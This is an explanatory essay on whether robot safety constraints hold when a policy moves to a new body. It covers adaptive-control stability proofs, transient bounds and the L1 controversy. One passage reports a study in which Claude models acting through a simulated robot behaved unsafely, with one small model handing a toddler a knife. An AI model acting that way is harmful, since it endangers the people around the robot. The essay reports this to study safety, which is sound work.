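# Do safety constraints survive when a robot foundation model changes bodies?

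## What changes when a robot policy moves to another body

A robot policy turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers have mostly built or trained each policy, today usually a neural network, for one machine. Researchers now also train cross-embodiment policies, each meant to control many different bodies, and some of these can control robots that were not in their training data. Embodiment here means the parts and properties of a robot's body that affect control: its links, joints, masses, motors and sensors, and the limits of each. An embodiment shift is a change of body between training and use, or during use. Examples include swapping one arm for another, a knee locking, and a load being strapped to a walking robot's back.

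Robots also work under safety constraints, conditions that must hold at every moment. For example, an elbow must not turn past its stop, and a gripper must not crush a hand. Control engineers write such a condition as h(x) ≥ 0, where x is the robot's state (the positions and speeds of its joints and trunk) and h is a function that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A policy moved to a new body may need a fraction of a second, or much longer, before it controls that body well. During this period, called the adaptation window, the robot can violate a constraint even if it eventually completes its task.

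### The loop from observation to motion

A policy runs in a closed loop. Sensors deliver an observation, the policy computes a command, a lower-level controller turns the command into motor torque, the body moves, and the sensors measure the result. Policies for legged robots commonly repeat this loop about 50 times a second.

The command is often a target position, with the torque left to the lower level. In the walking controller of Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, the network outputs a target angle q* for each joint, and a proportional-derivative (PD) controller computes the torque:

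τ = K_p (q* − q) − K_d q̇

Here q is the joint's current angle and q̇ its speed. With a gain K_p of 20 newton-metres per radian, a target half a radian away from a resting joint produces 10 newton-metres of torque, regardless of the load on the joint. If the limb beyond the joint has twice the moment of inertia, the same torque gives it half the acceleration. If the joint has jammed, the torque pushes against the jam without moving the joint. The policy receives information about these effects only in its next observations, after the torque has been applied.

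A controlled system's transient is its behaviour before it settles. After a policy moves to a new body, the transient can be rough for three reasons. The controller may have a wrong estimate of the body. Every controller's model also leaves out some real behaviour, such as motor lag or flexing links, called unmodelled dynamics. Finally, the motors and brakes have limited control authority, meaning the force, torque or braking they can deliver.

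A robot foundation model sits at the front of this loop. It is a large policy, trained on data from many tasks and often many robots, that developers reuse across settings. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) describes one common kind, the vision-language-action model, which controls a robot directly from text and camera images. General-purpose language models can now do the same work. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two of them highest for robot control, ahead of every dedicated robot architecture. The back of the loop does not change, so even a broadly trained model still acts through one set of gears and one PD controller.

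### Dream-1 and the work left on a new robot

Moving a policy to an unfamiliar body is already a commercial service. In October 2026 Dream Labs, a start-up founded by former Nvidia researchers, released a model called Dream-1. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) says customers can pay from $3 an hour to connect a new two-armed robot with parallel grippers to a public interface and have it perform tasks without fine-tuning or demonstrations from that robot. Eight months earlier, the team's previous model, DreamZero, still needed half an hour of data from each new robot, according to *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026).

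The company that makes the model reports early signs of generalisation to new bodies, but much of the public support for this consists of selected clips. Koetsier (2026), in *Robot Brains For 75 Cents/Hour?*, gives a success rate of 80% for simple pick-and-place work. 吕 (2026), in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子*, written for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, reports an average task score of 59% in the company's own evaluation. Both numbers measure task performance, so a run can score full marks even if the robot hits the table hard.

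The Yicai report's more important detail for safety is that Dream-1 outputs gripper poses, which specify where each gripper should go and whether it should open or close. It does not plan the path of the whole arm, and 吕 notes that it may therefore fail near obstacles, near joint limits, or on arms whose geometry differs greatly from those it has encountered. Other software has to convert each pose into joint angles. Whether the arm stays within its joint and torque limits and keeps its elbow clear of obstacles then depends on how well that software fits the robot.

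*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work that remains when a robot manipulation model moves to a new robot. It defines the embodiment gap as the distance between what robots can share (models, representations and data) and its execution on a particular robot. It sorts the work on the target robot into four stages: connecting abstract plans to skills the robot can perform, aligning the model's outputs with the robot's control interface so that a command has its intended physical meaning, tuning contact and force on the real hardware, and handling safe stopping, retrying and recovery.

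The survey describes many ways the same command can produce different motions on different robots. If a new controller interprets the same output with a different speed or magnitude, the robot's motion and its contact with objects change. An instruction to move the gripper slightly forward can produce more pressure with one robot than with another, which hardly matters in a simple task but can mean excessive force in an insertion task. Replaying a recorded gripper path on an arm of a different length can put the goal out of reach or cause a collision.

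Three of the survey's researchers coded 21 systems or groups of methods by the stage at which the main work remains, and they placed none under safety and recovery. Each received only one primary category, so safety work may well remain once earlier work is done, and all three coders agreed on the stage for only 10 of the 21. Domae and colleagues conclude that stopping and recovering safely has not yet become a central research target, and they state explicitly that this does not mean anyone has solved it. Their check of public reports supports this conclusion, since seven of the nine groups of methods they checked gave no identifiable figures for safety events, human interventions or recoveries. Without such figures, a reader cannot tell whether the policy kept the robot within its limits or a researcher intervened to do so.

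### Three kinds of embodiment shift

The mildest case is a new robot that comes with a description of its body. The operator supplies joint axes, link lengths, masses, and limits on torque and range, and the policy or the software around it uses them. But Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) argue in *LocoFormer* that a detailed description requires extensive measurement and becomes inaccurate as parts wear. They instead propose a walking policy that receives no exact description.

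That alternative applies to a harder case, a new robot that nobody has described. Even then, the operator can still start the robot from rest, run it slowly, keep it behind a fence or hang it from a gantry, and have someone watch its first movements.

A change during a run removes those advantages. The robot is already moving when a motor weakens or a load is added, perhaps with people close by, and nobody may have noticed the change. The policy is also using an estimate of the body that is now out of date. Li and colleagues point out that most earlier cross-embodiment work assumes a known, unchanging body, but wear and changing payloads violate that assumption.

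The survey *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (2026) similarly divides the remedies into transfer to a given body, recalibration while the robot runs, and recovery after damage. These remedies overlap more than the situations they address. For example, recalibration can help both a robot whose body has not been described to the policy and one that has just picked up a box.

### How a policy can respond

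A policy can operate without any description of the robot's body. Its action depends only on the observation o, so that a = π(o), and a new body affects the action only by changing what the sensors measure. Training over a wide range of simulated bodies can make such a policy robust to changes of body, but it then uses one style of movement for all of them. A policy with a fixed description of its old body behaves in much the same way, except that it acts on a description that is now false.

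A robot policy can also take a description of the body as an input. If φ stands for the body's parameters, such as masses and joint limits, the policy becomes a = π(o, φ). For comparison, researchers use an oracle policy, which receives the true φ that no deployed robot has. The performance gap between an adaptive policy and its oracle shows how much the adaptive policy loses by not having the true φ.

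The remaining possibility is to estimate the body from recent history:

φ̂ = f(history),  action = π(observation, φ̂)

The hat marks an estimate. The history is a sliding window of recent observations and commands, and f is usually a second network trained in simulation to infer the body's properties from that history. Estimating these properties while the robot runs is called online identification. Some designs have no separate f. *DexFormer* (2026), a policy for robot hands, feeds the history straight into one network and leaves the estimate implicit in its internal activity, and LocoFormer does the same for walking. An explicit φ̂ has a practical advantage for safety because other software can use it or check it against plausible values.

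Estimating from history takes time. With the window Li and colleagues chose, the record holds 20 samples at 50 samples a second. A tenth of a second after a joint locks, 15 of those samples still describe the old body, and it takes 0.4 seconds to replace them all. A good network can react sooner by giving more weight to the newest samples, but in the first instants it has almost no data from the changed body. A longer record averages out more noise but takes longer to clear of old samples.

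### Which constraints depend on the body

Some limits are properties of the robot. Others come from the world around it, and the body then decides which motions respect them.

| Constraint | Where the limit comes from | What in the body matters |
|---|---|---|
| Joint range | End stops and cables of that robot | The range itself, which a jam or damage narrows |
| Torque | Motor and gearbox ratings | Motor strength, limb weight, load |
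| Speed | Motor ratings, or a rule about people nearby | Link lengths, which convert joint speed into hand speed |
| Contact force | The object or person in contact | Moving mass, stiffness, shape and material of the gripper |
| Collision | Positions of surrounding objects | Size and shape of every link |
| Balance | Gravity and the ground | Distribution of mass, footing, torque available to catch a fall |
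| Stopping distance | Free space ahead | Moving mass, braking force, delay |

Every row depends on the robot's body in some way. A rule such as "keep the hand below a quarter of a metre per second" can be worded the same way for different robots, but the calculation that checks it has to change with the body.

Stopping distance makes the dependence easy to compute. Take a mobile robot of mass m that moves at speed v towards an obstacle at distance D, with brakes that deliver a force F. It needs m v²/(2F) to stop, so the constraint is

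h = D − m v²/(2F) ≥ 0.

A 20-kilogram robot moving at 1 metre per second with 100 newtons of braking force needs 10 centimetres to stop. If it is 12 centimetres from an obstacle, its safety margin h is 2 centimetres. Adding a 10-kilogram load, with the same position, speed and software, raises the stopping distance to 15 centimetres and lowers h to minus 3 centimetres. A safety check that still uses the old mass classifies this state as safe. Even a perfect estimate of the new mass would come too late at this point, because 100 newtons of braking can no longer prevent the collision.

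Delay adds to the distance a robot travels before it stops. DreamZero runs its control loop seven times a second. If a brake command had to wait for the next update of a policy running at that rate, a robot moving at 1 metre per second could travel another 14 centimetres before it started braking.

### Where a constraint can sit

Designers can place a constraint at several points between training and the motor, and each placement depends on the body in its own way.

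The earliest place to introduce a safety constraint is the training data. A policy that imitates collision-free demonstrations tends to avoid collisions on bodies like the ones demonstrated. But nothing in the running system enforces this behaviour, and good behaviour in one medium may not carry over to another. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that Claude models that were nearly always safe in written scenarios became much less safe when they controlled a simulated robot in the same scenarios. One small model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so this figure does not estimate a real-world rate.

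In reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, the designer can subtract a penalty for each violation. Li and colleagues give joint-limit and torque penalties a weight of 200, against 2 for following the commanded forward and sideways velocity. Even with that weight, other rewards can offset the penalty. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes such soft constraints as part of the training objective, with every action still open to the agent. They need no explicit model of the robot, which makes them attractive, and most research on safe reinforcement learning uses them. The penalty is applied only during training, so afterward it affects the robot only through the behavior the policy has learned.

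Motor-level limits cap torque, speed or target angle while the robot runs, whatever the policy commands. The motor drive or PD controller enforces them, and they react fast. They usually belong to the installed hardware, so they come with the new robot if someone has set them correctly. But a cap on one joint doesn't account for nearby objects such as a table, and it can conflict with another constraint. For example, a torque limit that protects the gearbox may stop the robot from pushing hard enough to prevent a fall.

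A safety filter is a separate layer that checks each command and replaces any that would break a constraint. It can handle collision and balance, which involve the whole body, because it uses a model to predict where a command leads. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a common aim of such filters, forward invariance, which means that a state that starts inside the safe set stays inside it. However, the prediction depends on φ, and the filter in the braking example would have let through a command that caused a collision because its value for the mass was out of date. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) says that strict filtering requires an accurate model and a problem that always has a feasible solution, and that it leads to some excess caution. It recommends pairing strict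 filters at run time with soft penalties in training.

The last resort is a hardware interlock, a circuit or mechanism that cuts power or applies brakes when, for example, someone opens a gate. It works even if all the software is wrong, but it still has to suit the body. When the power is cut, a heavier arm coasts further and a two-legged robot falls over.

Retraining or replacing the policy leaves the last three of these protections in place, but a change of body can undermine all of them. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that measurements taken while a robot runs, such as regulated contact force or detected failures, come closest to measuring physical safety but often apply only to one embodiment and one arrangement of sensors. When a developer moves a well-tested filter to another arm, much of its test record therefore no longer applies.

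### Three strengths of survival

To say that a constraint survives an embodiment shift can mean three different things. The strongest is every-moment survival. If the shift happens at time t₀,

h(x_t) ≥ 0 for all t ≥ t₀.

Only a proof can support the claim that a robot policy's safety constraints survive a move to another body. A proof holds only under its assumptions, which typically limit how much the new body may differ from the old one.

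Per-run survival allows a stated risk. For a run of length T,

P( h(x_t) ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to T ) ≥ 1 − δ,

the form that *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for a safe set. The probability covers the whole run, which is much more demanding than the same probability at each step. A robot with an independent 0.1% chance of violation at each of 1,000 steps, 20 seconds at 50 steps a second, gets through only about 37% of its runs without one. The figure also depends on which bodies and changes the runs include. Suppose a joint locks in one run out of a hundred, and the robot breaks the constraint every time that happens and never otherwise. It still meets a 99% standard.

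After-window survival is the weakest:

h(x_t) ≥ 0 for all t ≥ t₀ + W,

where W is the length of the adaptation window. It permits anything in between. To mean something it needs a W that somebody fixed beforehand, or measured by another yardstick such as how closely the robot follows its commanded speed. Otherwise one could declare the window closed whenever the violations happen to stop. Averages over a run can hide the same problem, since a constraint that fails throughout a 0.4-second window fails for only 2% of a 20-second run.

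These categories partly follow *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), which ranks constraints as hard, probabilistic and soft. A soft constraint encourages safe behaviour but does not guarantee it at any particular moment, so having only a soft constraint on the new body does not count as survival in any of the three senses.

How much it matters that a policy meets a safety constraint after its adaptation window depends on whether the robot can undo any damage done earlier. A joint that briefly exceeds its speed limit may be unharmed, and a policy that then stays within the limit has performed acceptably. Failures of balance or contact force can be irreversible. A robot that falls in the first 0.4 seconds may never reach the end of its adaptation window, and improving its grip later does not repair a hand it has already crushed.

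## What stability theorems say about the first seconds

Adaptive control is the branch of control engineering for systems whose properties are partly unknown, such as a robot's body in this case. An adaptive controller changes its own gains while it runs, using the errors it measures. Engineers took up the idea for aircraft autopilots in the 1950s, and by about 1980 they had proved several designs stable. A learned policy that estimates its body's properties from recent motion works in much the same way, so these proofs are the obvious place to look for a guarantee that covers the period when the policy is still adapting.

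### What the classical theorem guarantees

Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, go through the standard argument for a plant with a single state x:

ẋ = −a_m x + b(u + θx)

Here u is the command, a_m and b are known positive constants, and θ is an unknown constant. A controller that knew θ could cancel the term θx, and the plant would then follow a reference model, a simulated system that behaves as the designer wants. The adaptive controller uses an estimate θ̂ instead. It corrects the estimate at a rate proportional to the state times the tracking error e, which is the gap between the reference model and the plant:

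dθ̂/dt = −Γ x e

The constant Γ is the adaptation gain. The proof rests on a quantity that behaves like energy, called a Lyapunov function:

V = ½e² + (b/2Γ)(θ̂ − θ)²

Differentiating V and substituting the equations above gives dV/dt = −a_m e², which is never positive. V therefore cannot grow, so the tracking error e and the estimation error both stay bounded. A further step shows that e tends to zero, although the estimate θ̂ need not approach the true θ.

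"Bounded" means only that the signal never exceeds some finite number, so the theorem can hold whether a joint swings through a tenth of a radian or ten radians. For a safety constraint, the theorem guarantees after-window survival at best, and it doesn't give the length W of the window.

The proof gives a bound on e that the theorem leaves out. V never exceeds its starting value, so if e starts at zero, it can never exceed √(b/Γ) times the initial error in θ̂. This bound depends on how wrong the first estimate was, which nobody knows for an unfamiliar body.

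### A worked example

A still simpler controller makes the gap visible. Take an unstable plant with a gain k that rises for as long as the state is away from zero:

ẋ = ax − kx,  k̇ = γx²,  k(0) = 0

Any constant k above a would stabilise this plant, but the controller does not know a. Multiplying the first equation by 2x gives d(x²)/dt = 2(a − k)x². Dividing by k̇ removes time from the problem:

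d(x²)/dk = 2(a − k)/γ

Integrating from k = 0, where x = x₀, gives

x² = x₀² + (2ak − k²)/γ.

The right-hand side is largest at k = a, so |x| peaks at √(x₀² + a²/γ). After the peak, x falls to zero and k settles at a + √(a² + γx₀²). This convergence holds for any positive adaptation rate γ the designer picks.

Let a = 2 and x₀ = 0.1, and suppose safety requires |x| ≤ 1, so that h = 1 − |x|. With γ = 1, the state peaks at 2.0 after about 1.8 seconds and stays above the limit for 1.3 seconds. With γ = 100, it peaks at 0.22, well below the limit. The same theorem covers both runs. In both, k ends slightly above 4, about twice the value needed, so the controller stabilizes the state without identifying a.

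Knowing an upper bound on a would have helped more than either setting. If the designer knew that a could not exceed 3, a fixed gain of 4 would make x shrink from the first instant without adaptation.

### Why faster adaptation is no free cure

The run with γ = 100 seems to argue for adapting as fast as possible, but real robots have delays. Suppose 0.1 seconds pass between the calculation of a command and its effect. With a constant gain the plant then obeys

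ẋ(t) = 2x(t) − k x(t − 0.1),

which is stable only for k between 2 and about 14.5. At the upper limit the state oscillates at 14.3 radians per second, and each correction arrives just late enough to keep the oscillation going.

With the adaptive gain, no correction reaches the plant in the first 0.1 seconds. During that time the state grows from 0.1 to 0.122 and the gain k climbs to about 0.00123γ. If γ is above roughly 11,800, k passes 14.5 before the first correction takes effect, and it cannot fall again because the law only raises it. Smaller values of γ can also push k past 14.5, since k continues to rise while the delayed corrections take effect.

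More realistic adaptive laws have the same weakness. Hovakimyan and colleagues analyse a case in which the standard law reduces to an integral controller, which reacts to the accumulated error. Their formula gives the phase margin, which is the extra phase lag the loop can tolerate. Dividing this margin by the frequency at which it applies gives the tolerable delay.

| Adaptation gain Γ | Phase margin | Delay that destabilises the loop |
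|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18° | 0.10 s |
| 100 | 5.7° | 0.010 s |
| 1,000 | 1.8° | 0.001 s |

A walking policy that acts 50 times a second issues a command every 0.02 seconds, and that interval alone is longer than the delay in the second row. Nguyen's *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* shows that the delay the standard design can tolerate tends to zero as the adaptation gain grows. In one of the paper's simulations, a delay of 0.002 seconds made the system unstable.

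### Three time scales and a falling robot

*Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) reviews adaptive methods that looked sound and then became unstable without warning. Anderson explains the difficulty by comparing how fast the controlled plant moves, how fast the controller can learn about it, and how fast the plant's properties change. Adaptive control is easiest when the plant moves fastest, learning is slower, and the properties change slowest. Gradual wear in a gearbox fits that order, but a joint that locks in mid-stride changes the body faster than the controller can learn.

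The result can be what Anderson calls temporary instability, in which the current controller would destabilise the plant if left unchanged, but adaptation eventually replaces it with a good one. The worked example stays in this condition until k reaches 2, which takes 1.8 seconds with γ = 1 and 0.65 seconds with γ = 100. The convergence proof covers this period but does not rule out collisions during it.

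For a legged robot the cost of waiting is easy to estimate. Treat the body as an inverted pendulum with its mass 0.4 metres above the ground. Near the upright position a lean grows at the rate

λ = √(g/l) = √(9.81/0.4) ≈ 5 per second.

The adaptation module of Li and colleagues' quadruped uses a 0.4-second history. The unstable part of the motion is z = φ + φ̇/λ, where φ is the lean and φ̇ its speed, and in that time it grows by a factor of e^(4.95 × 0.4), or about seven. A robot that starts at rest with a lean of 2 degrees reaches about 7 degrees, while one that starts with the same lean but is already tipping at 10 degrees per second reaches about 14.

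Whether the robot can still recover depends on its control authority. If its motors can hold a lean of at most 8 degrees, they can bring the pendulum back only while z is below 8 degrees. Starting from 2 degrees, z reaches 8 degrees after ln(8/2)/4.95, or 0.28 seconds, well before the history has filled with data from the new body.

This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that the old policy does nothing useful in the meantime, and because it ignores stepping. A policy with a slightly wrong model of the body often still pushes in the right direction, and a legged robot can step to move its support under its falling trunk. A taller robot also has more time, since with the mass at 1 metre the factor over 0.4 seconds is 3.5 instead of seven.

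### The MIT rule

Slow learning is one hazard. Another is that an adaptive law can work in one test and fail in the next for no visible reason. Anderson's first example is the MIT rule, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised in the late 1950s. It moves a parameter θ in whatever direction reduces the squared error:

θ̇ = −γ e ∂e/∂θ

Here e is the plant's output minus the output of the reference model. The rule came with no proof of stability, and a small case shows what can go wrong. Let the plant be ÿ + ẏ + y = θr, with a constant command r, and let the reference model be the same plant with θ = 1. The rule then becomes θ̇ = −γre, and the combined system has the characteristic equation

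s³ + s² + s + γr² = 0.

This system is stable only if γr² is below 1, where r is the command. With γ = 0.5, the system works well at a command of 1 but becomes unstable at a command of 2, even though neither the plant nor the software has changed. A test at the smaller command would not reveal the instability at the larger one.

### The Rohrs counterexample

The proofs of the 1970s replaced rules like this with laws derived from Lyapunov functions. But they assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of integrations between a command and its effect on the output. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when that assumption is slightly wrong. Their plant was

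y = [2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] u.

The designer knows only about the first factor, a slow response with a time constant of one second. The second is a well-damped lag, such as a motor might add, that delays slow signals by about 0.13 seconds. The reference model was 3/(s + 3). The controller was u = k_y y + k_r r, and the adaptive law adjusted k_y from a starting value of −0.65 and k_r from 1.14. Without the hidden lag, gains of −1 and 1.5 would match the reference model exactly, so the controller started fairly close to the correct gains.

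Rohrs and colleagues then applied the command r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t). The output oscillation and the gains grew together, and the system became violently unstable within the 20-second simulation. With a sine wave of slightly larger amplitude at 8 radians per second, they saw no instability.

The adaptive law multiplies two signals and integrates the product. When both signals contain a sine wave of the same frequency, the product usually has a nonzero average, so its integral grows without limit unless the error disappears.

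At 16.1 radians per second, the error cannot disappear. The plant's response there is about −0.059, so its output is exactly reversed relative to the command. With any fixed gains k_y and k_r, the output of the whole loop is therefore either in step with the reference or exactly reversed. Neither matches the reference model's lag of 79 degrees, so the law keeps adjusting the gains.

Small disturbances caused a slower failure. With a constant command of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin(8t) on the output, the output seemed to settle while k_y drifted away over several hundred seconds. With fixed gains, this plant becomes unstable once k_y falls below about −17, and the drift eventually led to instability. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance left in the output. Halving that disturbance quadruples the time to failure, so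 a short acceptance test of a robot could easily miss the fault.

In an earlier MIT report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other control methods. The published 1985 version is milder and allows their use where engineers can guarantee stable control by other means, such as switching to a known stable backup controller or adding other "safety nets".

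### The replies

Karl Johan Åström gave a different explanation in a commentary printed after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues. A constant command carries only enough information to determine one parameter, but the adaptive law was adjusting two. The two parameters could therefore settle anywhere along a curve, and disturbances pushed them along it until the loop became unstable. A command with a large enough sine wave at a low enough frequency would determine both parameters and prevent the drift. For cases where the command can't be chosen, Åström suggested monitoring how informative it is, and adding small test motions or switching adaptation off when it isn't informative enough.

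Anderson describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify every adaptive algorithm, and places it among failures that can be explained and fixed. The calculation at 16.1 radians per second supports that view, since no two-gain controller could follow the fast signal used in the experiment. A designer can avoid this failure by keeping the command and the adaptation within the range where the simple model is accurate.

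The rebuttal is less reassuring, though, when the robot's body is unfamiliar. An autopilot's designer can limit the commands and measure the hidden lag. But when a walking robot's foot strikes the ground or a gripper touches a table, the impact creates fast signals that limiting commands can't prevent, and nobody has measured the new body's hidden lag.

Adapting slowly does not guarantee stability either. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) point out that small hidden time constants can destroy the mathematical property the classical proofs rely on. They treat slow drift as a kind of instability that feedback systems with fixed gains do not have.

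### Repairs and their price

Ioannou and Kokotovic (1984), in *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control*, identified five ways adaptive control systems can become unstable, including parameter drift and adapting too fast. They also modified the adaptive law to keep all signals bounded despite unmodelled dynamics and disturbances, for a large set of starting conditions. Engineers now choose among several such modifications. Projection confines the parameter estimates to a range fixed in advance. A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is small enough to be noise. Leakage pulls the estimates back towards a default value, and normalisation slows adaptation when signals are large.

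These repairs were meant to keep signals bounded, and they can leave the first excursion unchanged or make it larger. In the worked example (a = 2, x₀ = 0.1, γ = 1), the peak was 2.0 before any repair.

| Repair | Changed law for k | Result without delay |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | k stops rising at 10 | Peak still 2.0, but k can no longer reach the value of 14.5 that a 0.1 s delay makes unstable |
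| Dead zone | k̇ = 0 while \|x\| < 0.2 | Peak 2.01; adaptation starts 0.35 s later |
| Leakage | k̇ = γx² − 0.1k | x returns in shrinking bursts and settles near 0.45 instead of 0 |
| Normalisation | k̇ = γx²/(1 + x²) | Peak 7.4 |

Normalisation increases the excursion the most because it slows learning when the state is large. The same integration as before gives 1 + x² = (1 + x₀²)e^(a²/γ) at the peak, so the excursion now grows exponentially with a²/γ.

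Nguyen gives an example of why engineers accept such drawbacks. The regulator uses the same law as the worked example, but with the sign of the gain reversed. Under a slowly fading disturbance, the state, the command and the disturbance all stay bounded while the gain drifts towards minus infinity. In Nguyen's simulation, the gain has passed −180 after 5,000 seconds, although the state is close to zero. With the gain drifting this way, even a small delay would eventually make the system unstable.

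Nguyen's fix, the optimal control modification, adds a damping term to the adaptive law, which lets the engineer calculate in advance how much delay the system will tolerate at high adaptation gains. For a simple unstable plant, the calculated tolerance was 0.28 seconds, whereas a delay of 0.002 seconds had destabilised the standard design. In exchange, the state settled at 1.5 instead of the reference model's value of 1. With a safety limit of 1.2, the modified controller would still have met the theorem's criteria for stability, but the state would have stayed above the limit permanently.

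### Theorems that do bound the transient

In *Transient bounds for adaptive control systems*, Zang and Bitmead (1994) calculated bounds on the size of the transient, including the constants that general stability theorems usually leave unspecified. Their bounds hold only locally, and only if the initial state lies within a known range and the motion is varied enough to reveal the parameters. Unless both conditions hold, they warn, extreme transient excursions remain possible even in a system with guaranteed convergence. A robot that changes bodies mid-run may meet neither condition, because it is already moving and its motion suits the task but may not reveal the parameters.

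*Classical Pole Placement Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) drops the requirement of varied motion. It proves a bound of the same form as for an ordinary linear system: the effect of the initial state fades exponentially, and each past disturbance contributes an amount that also fades. In outline, at time step t,

size of state ≤ c λᵗ × (initial size) + c × (fading sum of past commands and disturbances), with 0 < λ < 1.

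The paper attributes the improvement to an estimator that keeps responding to new data, and it extends the result to some unmodelled dynamics and changing parameters. The result is much stronger than boundedness, because a small disturbance can have only a proportionally small effect. Whether a particular limit holds still depends on the constant c. If c is 50, an initial deviation of 0.1 could in principle reach 5 before it fades.

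### L1 adaptive control and its critics

L1 adaptive control is the most direct attempt to guarantee behavior in the first seconds. *Guaranteed Transient Performance with L1 Adaptive Controller* (Cao and Hovakimyan, 2006) derives bounds on both the state and the command that tighten as the adaptation gain rises, and tests the method on a simulated robot arm with changing friction.

The design adds two parts to the standard controller. One is a predictor, a running simulation of the plant that uses the current estimate θ̂ and learns from the difference between its state and the real one. The other is a low-pass filter that removes fast variations from the command before it reaches the motors. Estimation can then be very fast inside the computer, while the filter determines how fast the motors respond. If |θ| is at most θ_max and the predictor starts in the plant's true state, the prediction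 error satisfies

|x̂ − x| ≤ 2θ_max/√Γ at every moment.

With θ_max = 2, an adaptation gain Γ of 100 gives a bound of 0.4, and a gain of 10,000 gives 0.04. *Stability Margins of L1 Adaptive Controller* proves that, in this design, a higher adaptation gain improves both the transient response and the stability margins. Hovakimyan and colleagues find that the phase margin approaches 90 degrees as Γ grows, whereas the standard design's phase margin falls to zero.

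The bound limits the plant's distance from a second reference system, not from the ideal reference model. In this second system, the controller uses the true θ but has to act through the filter. Fast disturbances still affect this system, and it is stable only if the filter is fast enough for the uncertainty. To ensure |x| ≤ 1, a designer must bound the second system's state and then add the bound on the plant's distance from it.

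Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, object that the adaptation contributes nothing lasting. Their argument fits in a few lines for a single state. Write the plant as ẋ = −a_m x − θx + u, and the filtered controller as u̇ = −k(u − θ̂x). Rearranging the plant equation gives u − θx = ẋ + a_m x, and substituting this into the controller gives

u̇ = −k(ẋ + a_m x) + k(θ̂ − θ)x.

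Apart from the last term, this is a proportional-integral (PI) controller with gains k and k·a_m that do not depend on θ. Ortega and Panteley prove that the last term vanishes over time whenever the signals stay bounded. They also prove that if the plain PI controller fails to stabilise the plant, the L1 controller fails too. They are not surprised that the L1 controller has worked in some applications, since PI control is known to be robust.

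They also object to the transient bound because noisy sensors make it impossible to start the predictor in exactly the plant's state. But a small initial mismatch δ adds only a small error, since the same Lyapunov argument then gives a bound of √(δ² + 4θ_max²/Γ). No adaptation gain can remove that error, and the calculation doesn't cover continuing sensor noise.

Other specialists reached similar conclusions. Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014) found in *L1-Adaptive Control* that the filter worsens the bounds on performance and stability margin compared with the standard design, and that very high adaptation gains can cause numerical problems and make the scheme less robust to unmodelled dynamics. *What is L1 adaptive control* calls some published comparisons in the method's favour misleading and presents the choice as a trade-off between a good transient and robust stability. Supporters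 disagree, and the University of Illinois' *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* maintains that the method allows arbitrarily fast adaptation with a delay margin that stays above zero.

The two sides differ partly over which variable to hold fixed. The supporters are right that, with a fixed filter, faster estimation need not use up the delay margin. But the filter cannot be arbitrarily fast or slow. For an unstable plant with a = 2, the equivalent PI controller needs k above 2, and a delay of 0.1 seconds limits k to somewhat less than 14.5. The body and its delays set these limits, and adaptation in software does not change them. If a new body raises a until the two limits meet, this design has no safe setting.

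### Switching among ready-made controllers

An engineer can prepare several controllers, each for a different possible body, instead of continuously adjusting one. In multiple-model adaptive control, software runs a model of each body in parallel and compares each model's predictions with the measurements. A supervisor then selects the controller for the best-fitting model. This can be much quicker than gradual adaptation, because the right controller is available as soon as the supervisor identifies the body.

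Until then the robot may be running a controller that makes matters worse. Supervisors usually hold each choice for a minimum time, because very rapid switching can itself destabilise a system. If the minimum is 0.1 seconds and a wrong controller lets the 0.4-metre pendulum fall freely, each wrong choice multiplies the unstable part of its motion by 1.6. Three in a row multiply it by 4.4, enough to carry the robot from its starting tilt of 2 degrees beyond the 8-degree limit of recovery. A controller that actively pushes the wrong way would reach that limit sooner.

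A model that fits the data well does not guarantee a good choice of controller either. Anderson warns that a model identified while one controller is running is valid only for a limited range of other controllers. For example, the simple model 2/(s + 1) closely predicts how the plant of Rohrs and colleagues responds to slow commands when k_y = −1. The same model predicts that k_y = −20 would give an even faster, stable response, but the real plant becomes unstable at about −17. A supervisor that relied on this model would switch from a safe controller to a dangerous one. Limiting each switch to a small change of controller reduces this risk, but a robot whose new body needs a very different controller then takes longer to reach it.

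## Why a controller can misjudge the body it is driving

An estimate of a robot's body can be badly wrong and still predict every measurement correctly. This happens when the robot moves too little, or too regularly, for its data to separate one property of the body from another. A controller built on that estimate can work well until the robot moves differently.

### Fitting parameters to motion

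Take a body with two unknown constants:

ẏ + cy = bu

Here y could be a joint's speed and u the motor command. The constant c then stands for damping and b for motor strength, both relative to the joint's inertia. Least squares picks the estimates b̂ and ĉ that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors, Σ(ẏ − b̂u + ĉy)², over the recorded samples. Gradient descent approaches the same goal in small steps. It computes the current error e = ẏ − b̂u + ĉy and adjusts each estimate to reduce e²:

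db̂/dt = γeu,  dĉ/dt = −γey

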